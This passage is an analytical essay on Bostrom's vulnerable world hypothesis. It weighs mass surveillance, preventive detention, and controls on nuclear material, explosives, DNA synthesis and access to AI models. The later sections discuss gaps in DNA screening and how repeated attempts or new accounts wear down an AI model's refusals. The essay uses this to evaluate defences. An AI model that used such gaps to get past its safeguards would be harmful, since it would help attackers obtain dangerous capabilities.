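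The system stops an attack only if the sensor, the software, the reviewer, the dispatch and the arrest all work. If each worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the interception rate would be about 95 per cent. Each would have to work about 99.997 per cent of the time to reach an interception rate of 99.987 per cent, the rate in the earlier example where one success is catastrophic.

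### Which plots it could catch

Bostrom says the feasibility of such surveillance depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how easily the preparations can be observed, and whether the state can tell them apart from behaviour it does not want to prohibit.

Like ordinary police, the system would have more chances to detect a longer plot. If it had a 50 per cent chance of noticing a plot on any given day, independent of the other days, it would notice 99.988 per cent of plots within 13 days. The true figure would be lower, because a plotter who fooled the software one day would probably fool it the next.

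Tags would make much more behaviour observable, including what people read and type. The hardest part would be distinguishing plots from lawful behaviour. In the "easy nukes" story, someone building a bomb handles glass, metal and a battery, as does someone repairing a torch, and only the final arrangement of the parts would differ. A biologist making a pathogen can look much like one making a vaccine. If Bruce Ivins did send the anthrax letters, a camera round his neck would have shown him handling anthrax in a laboratory as part of his job, at least until he filled the envelopes.

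Bostrom finds it plausible that states could already deal with a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities if they fully used existing technology. They would probably do best against slow plots with distinctive preparations, which are also the easiest for ordinary police to detect.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that rate, monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections from the International Monetary Fund, puts world GDP this year at $123.6 trillion, so the share would be about 0.9 per cent. At the market exchange rates of 2019, when Bostrom's paper came out, it would have been about 1.2 per cent, so he may have used a measure of GDP that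 adjusts for price differences between countries.

Bostrom thinks the system's price might fall to $140, but he does not break that figure down. It comes to 38 cents per person per day to cover the tag, data connection, storage, software and all the staff. Suppose the software flagged each person once a week and an officer spent five minutes on each flag. The monitoring stations would need about 12 million officers on duty every day, or about 17 million employees if each worked five days a week. At $15,000 a year each, their pay alone would take more than a fifth of the budget.

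Poor countries could not afford this surveillance on their own. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, spending $140 per person would take 14 per cent of GDP. Richer countries would probably have to pay, because in the earlier example one unpoliced state of a million people used up the whole world's allowance for failure.

Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime. But this requires the police to use it against ordinary crime, and he says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly rejects. A system used only against mass destruction would cost nearly as much to run but would bring few of these savings.

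### Eight million false alarms

When a system looks for something very rare, most of its alarms are false even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotters, and that the software flags 99 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else (its false-alarm rate). It would flag 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people would be a plotter.

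How much the 80 missed plotters matter depends on the weapon. If each destroyed one city, the losses would be terrible but well below the 300 cities that counted as devastation in the earlier example. But a single missed plotter could be enough for devastation if each could start a pandemic that killed billions.

The calculation so far assumes that the software assesses each person only once, but with a tag that runs all the time, it could raise a false alarm about someone on any day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day would produce 8 million false alarms daily, and the average person would set one off about every two years and nine months. To keep the total at 8 million a year, the daily rate would have to be about one in 365,000.

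Human review would remove many of the false alarms. If the officers were as accurate as the software and made independent mistakes, they would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 8 million to about 8,000. They would also dismiss 79 of the plotters the software had caught, so the number missed would nearly double, to 159. But the officers would be watching the same footage, so they would repeat some of the software's mistakes.

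### Jailing people on a prediction

A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to prison than if it leads to a minute of questioning through the tag. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters and a sensitivity of 99 per cent, keeping to that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
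|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.000005% | 400 | 0.05 | 95% |

Jailing 800,000 innocent people would increase the world's prison population of roughly 11.5 million by about 7 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the increase would be about 70 per cent.

Bostrom's imagined 1 per cent threshold for jailing people gives nearly the same ratio. Among people just over the threshold, about 99 would be innocent for every plotter. Even 1 per cent is a demanding standard when plotters are so rare. A random person has a one in a million chance of being a plotter, so the evidence against him would have to be about 10,000 times as likely if he were a plotter as if he were innocent. A flag from software with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is only 990 times as likely for a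 plotter, so it would not justify jailing anyone by itself.

Bostrom mentions two milder policies in his notes. A state could bar people it only weakly suspects from the equipment and materials they would need, or it could make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. At $140 per person a year, tagging 800,000 people would cost $112 million annually, a ten-thousandth of the cost of monitoring everyone. But the state would already have to suspect the plotters, and most of the people in the American extremism data had no known criminal history.

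Legal scholars use the term "preventive justice" for restrictions placed on people because of what they might do. Courts already accept some of these restrictions. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allows judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial. The majority classed this detention as regulation rather than punishment, and stressed that the law required clear and convincing evidence of a specific threat. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the same reasoning would let Congress impose a night-time curfew on all unemployed people if it found that they committed much of the violent crime.

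Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner argued in 2014 that the state's duty to prevent harm conflicts with its duty to treat people as responsible and presume them innocent, because prevention can require the state to act before it has even reasonable suspicion. Bernard Harcourt warned in 2007 that better tools for prediction were changing people's ideas of just punishment, when those ideas ought to determine how the state uses the tools.

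Beyleveld and Brownsword (2019), in *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, share these concerns and propose that the state should restrict someone only if the evidence shows beyond reasonable doubt that he would otherwise have committed a serious crime. They would apply the same standard to measures against a whole class of people. They also consider the objection that it makes no sense to call a detained person a false positive, because nobody can know what he would have done. They reply that courts cannot observe past crimes directly either, and have to rely on evidence in both cases. They think wrongful detention is unjust because the state passes an adverse moral judgement on someone for his profile rather than for anything he did.

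Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, but if proof beyond it required a 95 per cent chance of guilt, a profile's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.000005 per cent, and no profile is likely to be that accurate. Evidence of an act could be accurate enough. A clear video of someone assembling a bomb leaves little doubt about what he is doing, and in many countries that is already a crime. The rule that Beyleveld and Brownsword propose would therefore forbid jailing people at a 1 per cent threshold, but it could allow the arrest of someone whom a tag had recorded building a weapon. It leaves open whether the state may watch everyone to get such a recording.

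A defender of preventive detention could point out that states quarantine carriers of dangerous diseases who have done nothing wrong, without proving beyond reasonable doubt that they would infect anyone. Beyleveld and Brownsword reply that a carrier is not morally judged in the way a suspected plotter is. This is a good reason to think wrongful detention is worse than unnecessary quarantine, but it does not show that the difference would outweigh the loss of several cities.

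### What phone records and cameras achieved

No state has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, but some have collected information about huge numbers of people who were not suspects. Until 2015, the US National Security Agency collected records of nearly all the calls that certain American telephone companies handled. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started with a number they linked to terrorism, then looked up its contacts and the contacts of those contacts. Until 2014, they could also look up a third round of contacts. If every number had 75 new contacts, the third round alone would include about 420,000 numbers.

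The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified material. In January 2014 it recommended that the government end it, though two of its five members dissented. The board could not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference, according to the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*. A news report quoted by Free Government Information, a website about access to government documents, adds that the board found no case in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown terrorist plot.

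The review is good evidence that collecting data on everyone can add very little to ordinary investigation. It is weaker evidence about the Panopticon, whose tags would record what people did and could expose a lone plotter who never telephoned anyone. Counting discovered plots also leaves out some uses of the records, such as quickly showing that a foreign plotter had no contacts in the United States.

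Cameras in public places have had clearer benefits. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of evaluations and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 per cent. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. According to a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, cameras worked better when somebody actively monitored them and when the authorities combined them with other measures. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates such reviews, has low confidence in this one.

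The advantage of active monitoring supports Bostrom's design, in which officers respond while an act is under way. But part of the benefit probably comes from deterring people such as car thieves, who can go elsewhere when they see a camera. Deterrence would do little against the apocalyptic residual. A reduction of 13 per cent is also far from making a crime virtually impossible.

### How AI changes the cost

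A shortage of people to examine the data has long limited mass surveillance. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said it would take eight million analysts to examine by hand the commercial satellite images he expected over the next 20 years. AI can do much of this kind of work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required to sustain surveillance at scale". This supports Bostrom's expectation that monitoring will get cheaper, but it does not show how close the cost of a full system is to $140 per person.

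AI also makes it possible to monitor people without giving them a tag, by combining data that companies and government agencies already hold. The computer scientist David Bader said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of pieces of data used to be computationally impractical, but that AI has made it trivial and the law has not caught up.

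The article covered a dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic over whether the department could use the company's models to surveil people in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow this and called AI-driven mass surveillance "incompatible" with democratic values. The company lost its government contract, and by March 2026 it was in a legal battle over being designated a national security threat. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a commentary siding with the company, argued that Americans should at least have a chance to think about AI-enabled mass surveillance before their government demands it.

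One company's refusal does little to limit domestic surveillance, because a government can turn to another supplier or run a model that anyone can download. Chatbots might also help people build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) tests this with requests about camera networks, biometric identification and covert monitoring. If chatbots prove useful, governments with few specialists of their own could set up monitoring more easily.

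Cheaper software helps mainly with classifying the footage and reviewing the alarms. The police would still have to reach the attacker in time. Plotters would also be just as rare, so a cheaper system with the same false-alarm rate would still flag 8 million innocent people. A more accurate system would flag fewer, but it would be hard to prove that it was accurate enough. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 0.013 per cent of plots, testers would have to run about 23,000 realistic trial plots without a miss. The trials would also cover only methods of attack that the testers had thought of.

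### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom argues for building such a system early because the warning of a danger could be far shorter than the years of work required. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and a blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. He also points out that governments recognized the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States could therefore develop the capacity for surveillance in advance but use it far less than fully. He admits that even a system on standby would carry a risk of tyranny, and suggests that technical and institutional safeguards might reduce it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) discusses how the power that AI surveillance gives states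 over their citizens could itself add to existential risk.

Having a surveillance system on standby would help only if the warning were long enough to switch it on but too short to build one from nothing. If switching it on took a month and building it took ten years, it would help with warnings of between a month and ten years. With more warning than that, states could wait and build it then. With only a few days' warning, as in Bostrom's example, even a finished system would be too late. There would be less reason to build early if AI cut the building time to two years, but more reason if it cut the time needed to switch the system on to a day.

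To switch the system on, the state would have to turn on the cameras, instruct the officers, and teach the software to recognize a weapon that nobody knew about when engineers wrote the software. People would also have to wear tags in peacetime, or live among sensors that the state could activate, because tags still in a warehouse would be useless.

An economic collapse that met Bostrom's threshold for devastation would cost at least five years of world output. If the system cost 0.9 per cent of world GDP a year and prevented every such collapse, it would pay for itself if the annual chance of one was above about 0.18 per cent, or one in 550. If it prevented only half of them, the chance would have to be above one in 275. A system on standby might cost less to run. This calculation leaves out the deaths the system would prevent, the loss of privacy and the danger of tyranny, which could easily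 matter more than the money.

People might also rely on the system too much. If it seemed to work, governments might spend less on vaccines, emergency planning and other protection, and a plot that got past the system could then do more damage.

Bostrom says the will to act may never appear without evidence of danger as clear as the loss of several cities. If he is right, a government that followed his advice to build early would be building when the public was least likely to support it.

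## Licensing and screening of materials, services and AI models

A state that cannot watch 8 billion people may still be able to watch a few hundred companies. If every attacker needs something that only those companies sell, the state can require the companies to check their customers without monitoring everyone else. Bostrom proposes this for biology. A small number of closely monitored providers would make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. This approach could not prevent his hypothetical "easy nukes", because their ingredients are everywhere.

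### What makes a control point work

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes an assessment of more than 200 possible control points in biology, from pipettes to safety cabinets. It picks synthetic DNA as the most promising. Its writers are not neutral, because they work at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening. Their reasons for choosing DNA also apply outside biology, and together with the nuclear case they suggest five conditions.

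| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Nearly every route to the weapon needs the item | The attacker takes another route. If a state restricted the special mice that scientists use to study coronaviruses, he could choose a different kind of pathogen |
| Few suppliers | Inspectors cannot check them all, and the attacker needs only one careless supplier |
| No easy substitute | People make their own, as hobbyists already do with the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria |
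| Identifiable buyers | Suppliers cannot tell an attacker from an ordinary customer. An order for petri dishes reveals almost nothing |
| Enforcement across borders | The attacker orders from abroad |

A control can fail because it lacks just one of these. For example, even if a material is scarce and its only domestic supplier screens buyers carefully, people can still get it if a foreign company will ship it to anyone.

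### Nuclear material

Weapons-grade nuclear material comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium requires industrial facilities that few besides governments have ever built. Almost all legitimate users are governments or companies they supervise. The number of countries with at least a kilogram of such material fell from more than 50 in the early 1990s to just over 20.

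Even so, the required reliability is very high. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes for planning purposes that someone could make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The world has more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so 25 kilograms is about one part in 48,000. Even careful accounting cannot detect a loss that small on its own. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. States therefore also rely on guards, seals and cameras, which are practical because so few sites need them.

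The record is good but not perfect. Since the early 1990s, police have seized stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium, mostly a few grams at a time. The two largest seizures, in Prague and St Petersburg in 1994, were of about 3 kilograms each. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, has pointed out that in nearly all these cases nobody had noticed the material was missing until the police found it. The seizures may therefore not account for everything that was stolen.

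Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both nuclear and chemical weapons. It bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly to look for uranium, but got nowhere near a bomb. It did make sarin, from chemicals it could buy through its own companies. Controls were only part of the reason for the difference, since enriching uranium is also much harder than making a nerve agent. But that difficulty makes enriched uranium scarce, and the controls depend on that scarcity.

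Borders have been the weakest part of the system. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using companies in several countries to make and ship the parts. Western intelligence agencies broke up the network only in 2003 and 2004. His customers were states, which could afford to build enrichment plants. A small group with the same drawings would still have needed a plant, the money to build it and years of work.

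### Explosives ingredients

The ingredients of home-made explosives meet far fewer of the conditions. Farmers, hairdressers and pool owners use some of them, thousands of shops sell them, and a bomb-maker who cannot get one can often use another. In the European Union, members of the public may not buy certain chemicals above set strengths without a licence, which only some countries offer. Stricter rules since 2021 also require shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

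It is hard to measure how many bombings such rules prevent, because bombings are rare and people who give up leave no record. Better measurements exist for illegal drugs, whose makers also depend on particular chemicals. In 1995 the US government shut down two companies that supplied a large share of the ingredients for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity and admissions nearly returned to theirs within eighteen.

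The comparison shows that shutting down a few suppliers can have a large effect, but that the effect can fade quickly once people find new ones. Drug makers had strong reasons to look for new suppliers because customers were still willing to pay. A lone bomber has no such market, so the same kind of control might delay him for longer. An organized insurgency is more like the drug trade. After Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in 2010, insurgents kept getting it from Pakistan, where it was legal.

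Two cases from 2011 show the value and limits of reports from suppliers. In Texas, the student Khalid Aldawsari tried to order a chemical for a bomb. The supplier and a freight company reported him, and the FBI arrested him before he could build it. In Norway, Anders Behring Breivik rented a farm, which made his purchase of several tonnes of fertilizer look ordinary. The security service had received his name months earlier because he had bought a small amount of chemicals from a Polish shop, but it did not follow up in time. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo, and he then killed 69 others in a shooting attack.

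### Screening DNA orders

A virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell. Many viral sequences are public, and a skilled laboratory can build some viruses from synthetic DNA without a natural sample. Scientists first did this with poliovirus in 2002. According to IFP, the DNA cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now. IFP also says there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

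Synthetic DNA meets the conditions fairly well. About 200 companies in the world make pieces as long as a gene, of which 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Good long pieces are difficult to make at home. An order also tells the supplier much more than most laboratory orders do, because it includes the sequence itself. Screening usually has four parts:

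1. *Customer check.* The supplier confirms who the buyer is, and looks at the buyer's institution, publications and any sanctions.
2. *Sequence check.* Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. *Review.* If the software finds a match, staff ask what the customer wants the DNA for and whether the explanation makes sense.
4. *Refusal.* If they are not satisfied, the company does not make the DNA, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

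Review is necessary because many buyers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous organisms, such as developing a vaccine or a diagnostic test. An attacker with a suitable job could therefore pass every stage. Bruce Ivins, who may have sent the anthrax letters, could have given a convincing reason for such an order.

Checking a sequence is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking a customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which the customer check cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs between $70 and $210. If a new customer placed only one order, the human check would add between 7 and 20 per cent to the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent.

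Even a small screening cost matters to a company if its competitors can avoid it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains why synthetic DNA companies like his want the government to regulate them. Screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a provider that skips it may win the business. Screening mostly benefits the public, which gives a company little commercial reason to pay for it. Independent tests have found that a determined buyer could get hazardous sequences from some providers because they screened poorly or not at all.

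### How much partial screening achieves

Gammack thinks that one provider's failure can undermine the work of all the others. IFP disagrees and argues that screening by about 80 per cent of providers would reduce the risk substantially, as long as attackers cannot tell which ones screen. It compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars had the tracker.

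Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who chooses a provider, may fail, and may then try another. A simplified version of their model takes two steps:

*s = chance that one order succeeds = 1 − (share of providers that screen × share of dangerous orders they catch)*

*chance of getting the DNA eventually = s / (s + (1 − s) × q)*

Here q is the chance that the attacker stops after a failed order, because the police catch him or he gives up. The figures below assume that q is one half and that providers who screen catch 90 per cent of dangerous orders.

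| Share of providers that screen | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance of getting the DNA eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Each extra provider that screens makes more difference than the one before. Casagrande's fuller model shows the same pattern, in which patchy screening helps very little but the benefit grows rapidly above 50 or 60 per cent coverage. All these figures assume that the attacker does not know which providers screen. An attacker who does know gets the DNA every time unless all of them screen. Gammack is therefore right about an attacker who knows the industry well, and IFP may be right about one who does not.

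The figures also depend heavily on q. If nobody reported failed orders and the attacker never gave up, he would eventually succeed, even if every provider screened orders and caught 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. A refusal therefore does much more good if the company also tells the police.

Partial screening may be less effective than the comparison with LoJack suggests. Car thieves steal repeatedly and want to stay out of prison, whereas some people who want to cause a catastrophe expect to die. But even someone who does not fear punishment wants his plan to succeed. The risk that an order will alert the police before he is ready could deter him from using that method, though he might look for another.

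Screening alone would fall far short of the 99.987 per cent effectiveness that prevention needed in the earlier example where one success was catastrophic. With q at one half, even universal screening would reach that level only if it missed no more than about one dangerous order in 15,000. But the attacker needs other things besides the DNA and can also fail at a later stage. Screening at the level IFP wants would more than halve the number of attackers who get the DNA, which would help a lot where attackers are few.

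### Who has to screen

American companies began screening voluntarily after the poliovirus synthesis. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. A 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required researchers to buy only from providers that screen as a condition of federal life-science funding, though a provider could qualify by declaring that it screened.

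The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026 with a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organization, explains the requirements. People and institutions with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. It must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers, so suppliers can no longer vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

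The policy does not cover anyone who works without federal funding. A privately funded laboratory or an individual may still buy from a company that does no screening. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. The policy therefore puts the firmest controls on researchers who already have an employer, a grant and a safety officer, and leaves out many of the people the weak-control assumption is about.

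The rule may also make unscreened suppliers easier to find. Researchers can obey it only if they can tell which suppliers have a certificate, and IFP warns that a public list of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. A law that covered every supplier in the country would avoid this problem, because attackers would have to assume that any supplier might screen.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays other objections from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap for shorter pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries that there are many ways to modify an organism without making its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get enough money for the work.

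Congress could extend the rule to the whole market. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in 2027. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and by leaders of companies that make the DNA.

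European rules are less advanced. The European Commission says that national screening rules differ or do not exist, which raises costs for companies and weakens prevention. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* reports that the Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common duties to screen and report, including for machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. In June 2026 the act was still a proposal, and Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported that negotiations between the EU institutions had not properly begun.

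| Place | Main rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Biotech Act, still a proposal in mid-2026 | Nobody until it becomes law |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |

IFP says that the British government has made compulsory screening a priority. It also cites an estimate that every £1 spent on screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the guess about how likely pandemics are.

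A rule in one large market can affect suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the conditions the United States sets for access to its market might spread screening around the world without a treaty. IFP found one German provider that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But a supplier that doesn't want American customers can ignore the rule.

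### Machines that make DNA on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The manufacturer can check who buys it, but after the sale no company reviews each order for DNA. The owner might lend the machine, sell it or leave it where somebody else can use it. Few laboratories have one today, and the machines mostly make short pieces of DNA, but according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, they could become much more capable and easier to get.

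One remedy is to build the sequence check into the machine. The American policy requires new synthesizers to make only what approved screening software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Cryptographic methods could allow this check even on machines without an internet connection. IFP also proposes certifying the machines' security and screening sales of the chemicals they use, which would keep a supplier involved after the machine is sold.

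The policy does not cover machines that laboratories already own. According to 王, it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old ones back. Adding a lock at the factory is much easier than retrofitting thousands of machines, so early rules matter more here than strict ones later. In November 2026, Monrad, Janika and Tessa wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they knew, nobody in the world worked full-time on securing these machines.

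Screening gene-length DNA may also become a less effective control. Monrad and colleagues, who work at Sentinel Bio, say that laboratories have new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces, so screening only long pieces is no longer enough. Short pieces are harder to screen because up to five times as many companies make them, perhaps 1,000 in all, and each piece contains less for the screening software to recognize. Monrad and colleagues also think many current screening methods need updating because AI systems have become more capable.

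Sentinel Bio is now looking for other control points, including collections of live pathogens, companies that do laboratory work for hire, and automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. Someone with a live pathogen would not need to build its genome. Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting screening, say they will give it a lower priority if technology makes it less effective.

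### Licences for laboratories and checks on staff

Bostrom suggests background checks on laboratory staff and licences to discourage people from experimenting with biology at home. Some controls of this kind already exist. In the United States, a laboratory that holds any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and the FBI checks everyone who has access to them. In Britain, a 2001 law requires laboratories to tell the government which listed pathogens they hold, and lets the police ask who has access to them.

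The Ivins case shows how much depends on the quality of these checks. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later examined his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The records had existed for years, but the people who decided on his access had not looked at them properly. American rules from 2012 require continuing assessment of staff who work with the most dangerous agents.

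Checks on staff have the same problem with rare events as surveillance does. In the earlier example of 10,000 specialists, there was only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them was willing to cause a catastrophe. A check that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of applicants would turn away 100 innocent people. Even if it caught every dangerous person, it would on average reject about 10,000 innocent people for each one. That may still be acceptable, because the rejected scientists could work on something else, but jailing people on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

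Licensing also does not cover people who never apply for a licence. In December 2022 a local official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. The operators seem to have sold medical test kits, and nobody has shown that they planned an attack, but the authorities found the laboratory by luck. To find such laboratories reliably, a state would have to watch buildings, purchases or people as well as licence-holders.

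### Tiered access to AI models

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can choose who uses it and for what. With tiered access, most people get a version that declines dangerous requests, and people the developer has vetted get fewer restrictions. Identity checks connect each account to a real person or organization, so that someone who loses access cannot easily open another account.

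OpenAI used this approach for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, the company said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, first to a limited set of organizations and then more widely.

| Who | What they get |
|---|---|
| The public | A version that declines advanced cyber requests |
| Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Wider access, with looser cyber restrictions that OpenAI plans to introduce in stages |
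| A small group of testers | The full cyber capabilities |

Screening the use of AI models resembles DNA screening, with a check on the customer and a check on the request. Its one advantage is that the AI developer can see a whole series of requests and cut off a user partway through, whereas a DNA company cannot take back a fragment it has already shipped.

The formula for repeated DNA orders also applies to repeated requests to an AI model. Suppose that safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and that each request is independent. Someone who could keep trying would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If each failure carried a 50 per cent chance of permanently losing access, their chance of ever succeeding would be about 2 per cent. Identity checks therefore matter as much as the quality of the refusals, because without them a banned user can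 open a new account and keep trying.

The purpose of a cyber request is harder to judge than that of most DNA orders. Someone looking for a flaw in a hospital's software may want to fix it or exploit it, and the work is the same up to the last step. The tiers exist because a model that refused such requests from everyone would also be useless to defenders.

A larger top tier is also more likely to include someone willing to cause a catastrophe. At Bostrom's rate of one such person in a million, the chance is about 1 per cent with 10,000 members and about 63 per cent with a million. Good vetting would lower both figures, but stolen accounts and careless colleagues would raise them. A company that keeps widening access to help more defenders gradually loses the advantage of a small group.

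No general law requires developers to restrict access in this way, though the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Biotech Act would add an advisory group on biosecurity, and the European Commission envisages that a scientific panel could alert the EU's AI Office to models that pose biological risks. Developers still largely decide for themselves how strictly to vet their users.

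### What a few months are worth

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot check who uses it, see what they ask, or take it back. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals. A restriction on a closed model therefore works only until somebody releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities.

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match its cyber abilities between early January and early April 2027. It could take longer, because Astra may be further ahead than usual and developers may decide not to release a model that dangerous. It could also happen sooner if the gap shrinks, and a single open-weight release anywhere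 would make those abilities available worldwide.

The benefit of a licence in that time depends on how quickly a defence can be ready. Suppose that a new capability would lead to an average of 0.8 successful attacks a year until the defence is in place, and that the licence prevents all of them while it lasts.

| Time needed for the defence | Chance of no successful attack, without a licence | With a 4-month delay | With a 7-month delay |
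|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 45% | 59% | 72% |
| 10 years | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.05% |

Vetted defenders can sometimes use the restricted model to find and fix software flaws within the shortest of these times, before attackers have anything as good. But a patch protects only those who install it, and many hospitals, factories and small firms are slow to do so.

Biological defences take much longer. The new American policy on DNA screening needs about 11 months to take full effect, and a model that appeared on the day the policy was announced would have an open-weight equivalent before then. Even in the fastest vaccination campaign in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid-19 vaccine. A few months of restricted access to a model would help against a biological danger mainly if governments had already prepared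 nearly everything else.

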